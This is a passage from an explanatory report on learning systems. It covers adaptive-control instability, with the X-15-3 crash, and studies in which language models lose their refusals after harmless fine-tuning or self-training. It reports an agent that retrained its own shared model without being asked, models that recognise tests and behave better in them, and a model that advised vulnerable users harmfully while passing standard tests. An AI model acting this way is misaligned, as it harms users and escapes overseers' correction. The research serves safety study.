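The system can also change which people provide feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT only for practical tasks after noticing its flattery, while one user wrote that lonely people begin to accept the flattery. Suppose 600 of an assistant's 1,000 users dislike flattery and 400 like it. If half of those who dislike it stop giving feedback, the 400 who like it become a 57% majority of the 700 still giving feedback, although nobody has changed their mind.

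Meta's data show how quickly feedback can go out of date. A reward model that learned from conversations up to September 2024 picked the reply people preferred in 60.8% of live chats from the same period. On the next three batches of data, its accuracy was between 50.0% and 51.3%, close to chance. Changing tastes are only one possible cause, since Meta was also releasing new chat models and features, which changed the conversations.

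A model's habits can also return through its training data. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so it could not reward them. The chat model's average emoji count per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the style of earlier messages in each conversation. When earlier versions of the model wrote some of those messages, each new version learns partly from their habits.

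## Can adaptation make a machine unstable?

A learning system can become unstable even when its feedback is accurate and its reward is correct. If it corrects itself too strongly, or reacts to old information, each correction can make the error larger. Engineers first met this problem in adaptive control, the field of designing controllers that adjust their own settings while they run.

An ordinary controller follows a fixed rule, such as how hard a motor should push when a robot's arm is 1 cm too low. An adaptive controller also changes the rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to the 1950s, when aircraft began to fly at such different speeds and heights that no single setting suited them all. In 1958, engineers proposed what became known as the MIT rule:

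rate of change of setting = −k × error × slope

The slope is how much the error grows when the setting rises slightly, and k controls the size of the corrections. If raising the setting would increase a positive error, the rule lowers the setting. This is gradient descent, the same principle used to train neural networks.

### Correcting too much, too late

Suppose the warehouse robot's grip is 10 newtons too firm, and the controller corrects it after each pick:

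new error = error − k × error

Each pick multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks toward zero for any k between 0 and 2. At k = 1.5, each correction overshoots by less than the one before.

Now suppose the force reading arrives one pick late:

new error = error − k × previous error

The table shows the error in newtons, assuming that it was also 10 on the pick before the first one shown.

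| Pick | k = 1.5, no delay | k = 0.5, with delay | k = 1.5, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | −20 |
| 3 | −1.3 | −2.5 | −12.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −2.5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 36.3 |

With the delay, k = 1.5 makes the error grow. To find the limit, look for a pattern in which every pick multiplies the error by the same factor, z. The rule then requires z² − z + k = 0. When k is above 0.25, the solutions are complex numbers, which represent an oscillation, and their size is √k. The oscillation therefore shrinks if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. (Below 0.25, the error shrinks without oscillating.)

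Longer delays require smaller corrections. k has to stay below about 0.62 if the reading is two picks late, and below about 0.15 if it is ten picks late.

### What the X-15's controller adjusted

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Moving its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at that height but could turn the aircraft sharply lower down. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the control settings. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

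The MH-96 adjusted the gain, which is how far the tail surfaces move for a given error in the aircraft's rotation. The k in the grip example is roughly the gain multiplied by the effectiveness of the surfaces. With a gain of 4 and an effectiveness of 0.2, k is 0.8 and the error dies out. If the aircraft then descends and the effectiveness rises to 0.5, k becomes 2, and with a one-step delay the error grows unless the MH-96 lowers the gain.

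The X-15's adaptive controller set its gain without measuring the air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the system was close to instability. When the oscillation passed a preset size, the controller lowered the gain. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes this as operating "at the cusp of dynamic instability".

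The MH-96 usually worked well. It flew 65 times, and NASA considered it better than the fixed settings for flights out of the atmosphere. Its designers also didn't need an accurate model of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

However, the controller judged its gain from a single signal, so it could err in either direction. Electrical noise could look like oscillation, so the controller lowered the gain when it should not have. In one case, it performed so badly that the pilot switched to manual thrusters.

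Large, slow commands could have the opposite effect. They pushed the electronics to their limits, so the part of the controller that set the gain could no longer detect the oscillation. The gain then kept rising until the tail surfaces were swinging as fast as they could move. NASA reports that on two flights this happened and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when pitch control used all their movement, none was left for roll.

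### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 on a high-altitude flight, which Barshi, Statler and Orr describe in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wing began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Malfunction lights came on. Adams then rocked the wings beyond the planned angles for another experiment, and the nose began to drift to the right.

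Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the nose was 15 degrees off course at the top of the climb, about 266,000 feet up. Adams switched to manual thrusters but did not correct the drift. The main attitude display was in a mode meant for an experiment, and his responses suggest he read it as if it were in its normal mode. Ground control kept reporting that the flight looked good.

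The drift continued until the aircraft was flying sideways, and just under four minutes after launch Adams reported a spin. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and swung the tail surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

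The air thickened quickly during the dive, so the gain needed to fall. NASA links the loss of control to the same kind of saturation as in the two earlier incidents. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) reports a simulation in which undamped oscillations kept the controller from adjusting its gain correctly.

The controller explains the end of the flight better than its beginning. In lecture slides, the control engineer Hovakimyan attributes the crash to a "non-robust adaptive controller", but in a later article NASA names the electrical fault as the initiating event. The experiment had flown safely at lower altitudes, and nobody had tested its motor for the thin air higher up.

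People also missed chances to stop the sequence. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when signs of malfunction appeared. Adams was also supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations.

But Barshi and colleagues also attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from those oscillations. So although the controller did not start the emergency, it destroyed an aircraft that had just come out of its spin. Engineers had known about the limit cycle and considered it harmless on its own. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

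### Flying it again in a simulator

Dydek and colleagues built a computer model of the X-15 and the MH-96, then made one tail surface lose 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off course, began to spin and dived. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller whose stability they could prove mathematically, the aircraft completed the flight, even though the damaged surface could supply the equivalent of only 6 degrees of movement instead of 30.

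The new controller adds an adaptive correction to a conventional controller that already works, and limits how large the adjusted settings can become. It also calculates how much of the error arises because the control surfaces have reached their limits and learns only from the rest, a protection the MH-96 lacked.

The simulation is good evidence that the newer design copes better with a damaged control surface, but weaker evidence about the accident. The 80% loss was an assumption, and it was permanent, whereas the real electrical disturbance ended shortly before Adams reported the spin. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, so the test didn't recreate the dive in which the real limit cycle began. A simple automatic controller also replaced the pilot, so a confusing display could not affect the result.

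Dydek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with modern controllers, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence for that. Their stability proof also covers only limits on how far the control surfaces can move, whereas those of the X-15-3 hit a limit on how fast they could move. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) presents a controller with guaranteed stability under both kinds of limit.

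### What a stability proof shows

Engineers soon found that the MIT rule could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the error. From the 1960s, they turned to a method named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It involves finding a quantity that measures how far the whole system is from where it should be, then choosing an update rule that never lets that quantity increase.

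For example, suppose the warehouse robot balances a tall box, and x is how far the box leans. In a simplified model, the lean grows at a rate of a × x if the robot does nothing, but the robot doesn't know a. It uses an estimate, θ, and pushes back with a strength of (θ + 1) × x. The lean then changes at a rate of

(a − θ) × x − x

If θ equals a, the lean dies out. Let the estimate rise at a rate of c × x², where c is the speed of learning, and consider the quantity

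V = x²/2 + (a − θ)²/(2c)

V combines the lean with the error in the estimate. Its rate of change is

x × [(a − θ) × x − x] − (a − θ) × x² = −x²

The two terms containing the unknown a cancel, so V can never increase, and the lean must shrink to zero, whatever a is.

The estimate can still be wrong, because learning stops once the box is upright and x is zero. If a is 2, c is 1 and θ starts at 0, the box ends upright from a starting lean of either 1 or 3, but the estimate ends at 2.41 in the first case and 4.16 in the second.

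### Calm, then a sudden failure

The proof also assumes that the sensor is perfect and the motor responds instantly. Suppose the readings contain rapid jitter of about 0.1. The update squares each reading, so the jitter never cancels out, and it raises θ by about 0.01 every second while the box stands still. If the motor acts a tenth of a second late, the box starts to swing more and more widely once θ passes about 13.5. Starting from 2.41, θ takes roughly 18 minutes to get there, and for most of that time the robot appears to be balancing the box perfectly.

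The motor's delay is an example of unmodelled dynamics, behaviour of the real machine that the engineers' equations leave out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) proved in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that a limited disturbance could have an unlimited effect on the settings of existing adaptive algorithms. The rising gain could then excite fast, unmodelled motions and make the machine unstable. Controllers with stability proofs were vulnerable too, because the proofs covered only the modelled behaviour.

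In the balancing example, θ can only rise, so the swings keep growing. Many other machines have controllers that can also lower their settings. When one of these machines starts to shake, the shaking provides the information that was missing during the calm, and the settings return to sensible values. The machine then settles, and the slow drift begins again. Engineers call these episodes of shaking bursts. Because they can follow long calm periods, a long record of smooth running is weak evidence that an adaptive system is stable.

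A better test is to disturb the system slightly and see how quickly it recovers. In the delayed grip example, the error halves about every two picks when k is 0.5 but only about every 13 picks when k is 0.9. The average error on an ordinary day might look the same in both cases.

### Inputs that reveal the truth

The settings can drift because calm operation provides too little information to determine them. Suppose the right grip force is p × weight + q × speed, and the robot only ever lifts 5 kg boxes at 1 metre per second, which takes 20 newtons. Both p = 2, q = 10 and p = 3, q = 5 fit this perfectly. For a 10 kg box at the same speed, the first pair predicts 30 newtons and the second 35, so lifting one such box would show which is right.

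Persistent excitation means that the inputs keep varying enough to reveal the true parameters. More exactly, whichever way the parameters are wrong, the mistake must produce at least a minimum amount of prediction error in every time window of a fixed length. The inputs must keep varying because the true values can change, for instance as the gripper's pads wear. The wind farm twin lacked persistent excitation because it learned from constant settings.

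But varied inputs disturb the system's work. In 1960, the control theorist Feldbaum argued that a controller has to probe the system to learn about it and also act cautiously enough to keep it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this trade-off to the one between exploration and exploitation in machine learning.

### The standard remedies

Engineers can also change the update rule by adding a *dead zone*, which stops learning when the error is small enough to be noise. In the balancing example, ignoring readings below 0.2 would stop most of the drift, but the robot would also stop learning from real errors of that size.

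Another remedy, *leakage*, constantly pulls each setting back towards a trusted value. If that value is 2.4 and the pull is 0.005 × (θ − 2.4) per second, the jitter can push θ only to about 4.4, well below the dangerous 13.5. But if the right value has changed, leakage also pulls the setting away from it. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that machine learning has a close equivalent in regularisation, which penalises large parameters.

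Engineers can also set a hard limit on each setting, as Dydek and colleagues did, but they have to know a safe range in advance. Slower learning helps too, but the controller then adapts more slowly when the machine does change. Adaptation is still useful with these remedies in place. Hussain finds in *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* that when the unmodelled effects are small, a controller can learn what is uncertain by adapting, which leads to smaller errors and wider safety margins.

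### What carries over to neural networks

Delayed corrections can destabilize any system that corrects itself, including software. Suppose a company adjusts its coding assistant's penalty for clarifying questions after every release, but bases each change on data from the release before. This is the delayed rule again, and the assistant could swing between asking too many questions and too few. Very frequent updates worsened the performance of both Yu and colleagues' robot fleet and the simulated city in TwinLoop, but neither study shows that delayed corrections were the cause.

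A learning system also has to account for limits on its actions. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy commands a speed of 2 metres per second, but a safeguard caps it at 1.5. The arm arrives late, and the learning process may respond by raising the command to 3. To avoid this, engineers can record both the action the policy commanded and the one the safeguard allowed, much as Dydek and colleagues separated the error caused by the tail's limits.

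Adaptation can also hide faults. On the X-15, pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the adaptive gain compensated. That kept the aircraft flying, but a system that is already compensating for one fault may be less able to handle the next. Monitoring how far a system has adapted is therefore useful even while it performs well.

The proofs transfer much less well to neural networks. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that adaptive control usually assumes engineers know the form of the equations and are uncertain only about the parameters. The unknown terms in the balancing example cancelled because the equation was simple and the robot could measure its lean immediately. A neural network policy may have billions of parameters that affect the robot's movements in complicated ways, and its reward may arrive minutes after the action that earned it.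 No realistic amount of varied work would be enough to determine every parameter.

Checking stability is difficult even for conventional adaptive controllers. Engineers normally measure a controller's margins, such as how much the gain could rise before the system became unstable. With a one-pick delay and k at 0.5, for example, the gain could double. Dydek points out that the standard methods for calculating margins don't apply while the settings are changing, and in 2007 called the lack of guaranteed margins the main obstacle to using adaptive control in aircraft. Engineers could estimate a neural policy's margins by adding delays in a simulator until the system started to oscillate, but they would have to repeat the test after each update.

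Stability is also only one part of safety. A robot arm can settle smoothly in a position that pins a worker against a shelf.

Engineers can apply more of stability theory if they let less of the system adapt. NASA did this with its Space Launch System rocket by adding an adaptive part to a fixed controller. The adaptive part strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its intended path and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, engineers tested it on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. A robot could similarly keep its neural network frozen and adjust only a few settings, such as grip force. If engineers know how those settings affect its movements, they may be able to prove that the adjustments stay stable, but the robot could learn only the changes that those settings allow.

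## Can new learning undo behaviour that passed its safety tests?

When training can change a robot's whole network, an update can weaken a behaviour unrelated to the new lesson, including one that passed a safety test, because the same parameters support many behaviours. The best evidence comes from language models, which can stop refusing harmful requests after training on harmless data. Engineers know which part of a robot's policy can change only if they restrict what it can learn, for example to adjusting its grip force.

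### How new training overwrites old behaviour

Suppose the warehouse robot sets its speed, in metres per second, by a simple rule:

speed = a − b × person

Here "person" is 1 when somebody is nearby and 0 otherwise. Training has set a to 1.5 and b to 1.2, so the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second in an empty aisle and slows to 0.3 near people, which passes its safety test. The owner then moves it to the night shift, when the building is empty, and rewards it for working faster. Training raises a to 2.0 but leaves b unchanged, because b has no effect when nobody is nearby. Back on the day shift, the robot passes people at 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 metres per second, although none of the night-shift data included a person.

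New learning can undo tested behaviour through catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues define in their survey of continual learning as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. Training does not reveal the decline, because the new data never requires the old behaviour.

One remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training. Training again on recordings of the robot slowing down for people would raise b to 1.7 and bring its speed near them back to 0.3. But somebody has to store the recordings, which may contain private data.

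Regularisation instead penalises changes to parameters that the old behaviour relies on. If training minimises (a − 2.0)² + (a − 1.5)², it settles at a = 1.75. The robot then gains only half the extra speed at night and still passes people at 0.55.

Engineers can also add new parameters for the new task, such as a speed bonus of 0.5 that applies only when nobody is nearby. The speed near people stays at 0.3, as long as the robot can reliably tell whether anyone is there. Chen and colleagues point out that separating parameters this way also makes it harder for one task to benefit from what was learned in another.

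### When a network stops learning

A network can also fail in the opposite way, learning new tasks more and more slowly after long training on changing data. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. One cause is units that get stuck at an output of 0. Many networks use units that output max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of their inputs. If updates push x below zero for every input the network receives, the unit always outputs 0, and small changes to its weights don't affect that output. Training therefore stops adjusting those weights, so the unit remains stuck and the network has less capacity to learn.

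A network that has lost some of its ability to learn can at first look like one that has finished learning. But a robot with this problem won't adapt when its pads wear, and it may not learn from a correction after an accident. To check, engineers can train a fresh network on the same recent data and see whether it learns much faster. Resetting units that contribute little can restore some of the ability to learn, but a unit that rarely matters may be the one that responds to a person lying on the floor.

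### Refusals that weaken after harmless training

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested how well refusals survive further training. They first taught LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, to refuse harmful requests, using 5,000 such requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then trained the model on one new skill (solving maths problems, classifying film reviews or writing Python code). Finally, they sent it harmful requests from three standard collections, and another model judged whether its answers were safe.

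After the maths training, the model gave unsafe answers to 66% of the harmful requests, even though the maths data was harmless. The unsafe rate was 46.4% after code and 6.2% after film reviews, so the damage depends heavily on what the model learns. When harmful examples made up 10% of the new data, the rate was above 75% for all three skills.

Systems that learn in deployment learn many things in sequence. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and LLaMA-3.1-8B with 3.2%. Averaged over the four training stages, the rates were 36.7% and 44.2%.

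These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the training used ready-made examples, not live feedback. The percentages may be quite different for a leading model that learns from its users.

### How much the remedies restore

Alssum and colleagues compared several ways to keep a model refusing harmful requests after further training. The first three columns of results show the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely after each kind of training. The last column shows how many maths problems it solved after the maths training.

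| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Rehearsal of stored refusals | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Penalty on changing important parameters | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| Penalty on changing internal representations | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Merging the changes from both training stages | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% |

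Rehearsal worked best. This version stores some harmful requests and the scores the safe model gave each possible next word, then penalises the new model for departing from those scores. The researchers stored one request for every 20 new training examples, or 250 for maths. When the maths data included harmful examples, storing 250 requests kept unsafe answers to 2.3%, and storing only 50 kept them to 3.5%.

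Rehearsal also made the model too cautious. In the same setting, the rehearsed model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training. The penalty on internal representations caused far fewer needless refusals (3.0%), but it failed when harmful examples reached 20% of the data, and unsafe answers rose to 55.6%.

The penalty on important parameters, known as elastic weight consolidation, adds this term to the training objective:

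penalty = Σ (λ/2) × F × (new value − safe value)²

The sum runs over all parameters. F estimates how much the old behaviour depends on each one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result resembled the compromise in the robot's speed rule. Many refusals disappeared after maths training, and after code training the model scored only 8.5% on a programming test, compared with 20.7% without the penalty.

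Bach and colleagues tried leaving out the training examples that do the most damage. For each example, they calculated the gradient, which shows how strongly that example would change the model's parameters. They kept the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to the median in size. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
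|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions of change for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selection by gradient size | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection also helped, but choosing by gradient helped much more. The gradient method needs no stored safety data, but it requires about 51% more computation and still left Qwen2.5 complying with harmful requests about five times as often as before training. The results varied widely between training stages, so the small gaps between the last two rows mean little.

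Bach and colleagues suggest that the largest gradients come from tasks with very short answers, which clash with an assistant's tendency to reply at length. That fits poorly with Alssum and colleagues' finding that training on film-review classification, which also needs only short answers, did the least harm. Engineers can't yet predict by inspecting a dataset how much training on it will weaken a model's safety.

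### Models that write their own training data

Some systems also produce the data they learn from. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model a passage and had it write down what the passage implied. The model trained on these notes, then answered questions without seeing the passage. Notes that led to better answers earned a reward, so the model learned to write notes that were easier to learn from.

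Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 32.7% of questions about a set of passages before any training on them, and 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. Training on notes it had written about the passages raised this to 39.7%, and to 47.0% once it had learned to write better notes. That was slightly better than training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But when Zweiger and colleagues applied these updates one after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. The reward covered only the new passage, so it did not penalise forgetting the earlier ones.

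Shao and colleagues measured how safety changes in models that train themselves by inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model they tested became less safe, although the data the models generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two longer runs, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Some of the tested models were base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so they had fewer refusals to lose.

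A computer-using agent lost more obvious protections after training on practice tasks it set itself. It stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

An agent may even retrain a model that its operator meant to keep frozen. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a test from September 2026 in which one model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. Researchers told the agent that the application was giving wrong answers, without mentioning training. The agent retrained the shared model and deployed the new version, which also changed future copies of itself. The researchers showed that such an update could remove a learned refusal. The agent had access to the model's weights, training tools and release system, so restricting that access would have prevented the change.

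### When only the memory or tools change

An agent can become less safe without forgetting anything. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept seven models' parameters fixed and let the agents save notes from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated home. All seven then carried out harmful requests more often. On one web test, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

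The content of the notes caused this effect. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38%. Notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done and rarely mention when to stop. Saving examples of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless tasks.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In one of Shao and colleagues' simulations, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers.

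An agent that writes its own tools can reuse them on tasks they don't suit. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such failures come from the agent's learning by pairing each learning agent with a copy that could not update itself. The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the copies failed none. The failure rate was highest when agents had changed their tools (56%), followed by their standing instructions (39%) and their memory (37%).

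However, the researchers had searched for tests that only the learning agent would fail, so 44% is not an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use. The gap was much smaller, though still clear, across all the tasks they tried during the search, with the learning agents failing 32% of the time and the copies 24%.

### When does a safety test expire?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 essay describes a learning system's safety test as having a half-life. It uses the example of a coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. The essay's three scenarios are thought experiments, but researchers have demonstrated parts of them.

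| Scenario | What researchers have shown | What remains hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant picks up hacking skills from security researchers | Models gain new knowledge from further training | A deployed model gaining a dangerous skill from its users |
| Users who object to refusals teach it to say yes | Refusals weaken after harmless training and self-training | Real users' objections causing this |
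| It learns to recognise tests and behaves better in them | Some models can tell when a setting is artificial | A model learning this from deployment and using it to pass safety tests |

The evidence is strongest for weaker refusals. The third scenario would be the hardest to detect because the test results would stay good. Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users came close to it, since their model learned to give harmful advice to a few vulnerable users while doing well on standard tests. Testing more often would not solve this if the system also learned from the test sessions, so engineers need to keep those sessions out of the training data.

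The most capable models did not yet learn continually when the essay appeared, but by late 2026 more of the systems around them were learning in deployment. Das and colleagues describe updates to memory, instructions and tools as a popular choice for agents built on frontier models, whose weights the agents' developers can't change. Cursor was already retraining its specialised coding model every few hours. Neither case involves a leading general-purpose model whose weights change continuously as the public uses it, so the essay's argument applies mainly to the memory and tools around such models.

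Unchanged software can also become unsafe after passing its tests if the conditions it runs in change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models speed up programs that check permissions. One shortcut, which passed every test, was to save each decision and check again only when the user's access token changed. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw a permission without changing the token, and the faster programs kept acting on withdrawn permissions.

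In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program because of its old test scores, although a correct one was available in every case. Rescoring the programs on current tests removed all 22 failures. Three programs still failed a separate set of tests, so the new tests had gaps too.

### How far can a system drift from the tested version?

The essay proposes limiting how far a system may move from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it passes that limit. The limit has to apply to the total change, because small losses add up, just as small rises in the robot's drop rate did. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its safety each generation, and so about 40% after 50 generations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

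Measuring the change in a network's parameters is easy but can be misleading, because small changes can have large effects. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and an update raises every weight by 0.001. The sum rises by 10. A small change in a network's output can also change a decision. If a robot stops only when it estimates the chance of a person ahead at above 50%, a shift in that estimate from 51% to 49% means that it drives on.

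Changing very few parameters can have a large effect. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an MIT experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* explains that the edit fixed a known bug. Like the changes made in training, it wasn't random. Bach and colleagues draw on earlier research that found a "safety basin", a region of parameter values within which a model keeps refusing. The basin has sharp edges, so a model can seem stable until one more small step makes its refusals collapse.

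Measuring behaviour is better, but an average can hide a dangerous change. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that stops refusing but otherwise answers as before has changed only 0.1% of its replies. This may be why the penalty on changed outputs did so little for Bach and colleagues' models, since ordinary training data contains few requests that call for a refusal. A useful limit would apply separately to changes in behaviour in dangerous situations, such as when a request is harmful or a person is close to a robot.

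Another proposal is to log every update, which would help engineers find out when a behaviour changed and what the system had just learned. But a reviewer who read all 5,000 maths problems in Alssum and colleagues' data would have found nothing to object to.

The essay also suggests separating the parts of a model that keep it safe from the parts that learn. This protects people only if the parts that learn cannot override the parts that keep the model safe. In the robot's speed rule, b looks like the safety parameter, but freezing it would not have helped, because the night shift changed only a. Bach and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters frozen, and refusals still weakened.

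Lastly, engineers could check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. If they knew, for example, that 50 particular features of a network produce refusals, they could inspect those features instead of trying thousands of requests, and might see damage before behaviour changes. The essay acknowledges that such tools do not exist yet, because current methods describe a model that does not change. Checking only the parameters would have missed the problem in Zhao and colleagues' agents, which became less safe while every parameter stayed the same. To catch that problem, a check would have to examine what the network computes when its input includes the agent's saved notes.

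## How can a learning robot avoid doing harm while it explores?

A robot can remember every safety lesson it has learned and still hurt someone when it tries something new. Learning by trial and error requires mistakes, and some can't be reversed. The warehouse robot might drop a box while trying a new grip, which would cost its owner $5, but it might also hit and injure a worker while trying a faster turn.

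Rare harms are also hard to learn from. Suppose the faster turn hits somebody once in 1,000 attempts and saves time in the rest. After 1,000 turns, there is still a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the robot has hit nobody. In that case, it would have evidence only that fast turns are better.

Engineers therefore restrict what the robot may try. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
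|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Average harm stays within a budget, often only once training has converged | A way to measure harm |
| Shield | No allowed action leads to a breach of a written rule | A model that covers everything the environment might do |
| Control barrier function | The robot stays inside a set of safe situations | Accurate equations for how the robot moves |
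| Simplex architecture | A simpler controller takes over while it can still keep the robot safe | A trustworthy backup and a correct rule for switching |

The last three are runtime safeguards, which block or replace unsafe actions whatever the policy has learned. They suit a system that keeps changing because updating the policy doesn't invalidate the safety guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using such safeguards alongside testing and verification, which can't cover every situation a machine will meet.

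### A budget for harm

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the robot a cost as well as a reward. Eitan Altman set out the mathematics in a 1999 book:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ × rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ × cₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over all possible outcomes, r is the reward at each step, c is the cost, γ is the discount and d is the budget. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per shift. Ignoring the discount, a policy that hits somebody once every 100 shifts on average meets the condition, which doesn't rule out any particular collision.

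A common training method subtracts λ times a measure of harm, such as the number of collisions, from the robot's reward, and raises λ while the harm exceeds a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per shift, and driving fast adds 2 to the reward per shift but raises collisions from 0.01 to 0.05. Driving fast gives a higher net reward until λ reaches 2 / 0.04 = 50. If λ starts at 0 and rises after each shift by 100 times the excess, it rises by 4 per shift on average. It then takes about 13 shifts to reach 50, during which the robot causes an average of 0.65 collisions. The final policy meets the limit, but the robot had to exceed the limit to learn it. Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep the policy within the limit after every update.

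Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, go further and limit the cost during every training episode. Their robot starts with a cautious policy that engineers have trained in a simulator or on old recordings. It may try a new action only if

cost so far + γᵗ × worst-case cost of the action, then the cautious policy < d

The cautious policy takes over when an action's worst-case cost is more than what remains of the budget. If the budget is 10 and the robot has used 4, then (again ignoring the discount) it may take an action with a worst-case cost of 5, but not one with a worst-case cost of 7. The worst case is the highest cost under any model of the world that fits the data. As the robot collects more data, fewer models fit, so it can explore further.

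Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method keeps the expected harm in every episode within the set limit. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the robot's movements follow fairly smooth laws, and that the models considered include the true laws.

### Checking each action against a model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed computing a shield in advance from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. In one example, a controller learns the most energy-efficient times to open the valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must not overflow or run dry. The open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and it must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time.

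The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 94, three seconds of inflow could bring the level to 100, which breaks the rule. A simpler check of only the present level would allow the valve to open at 94.

To compute the shield, software treats the problem as a game against the environment. It works backwards from the forbidden situations and removes every situation from which the environment could force one of them. The situations that remain form a set, W, and the shield applies one condition:

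allow action a in situation s only if every possible next situation is in W

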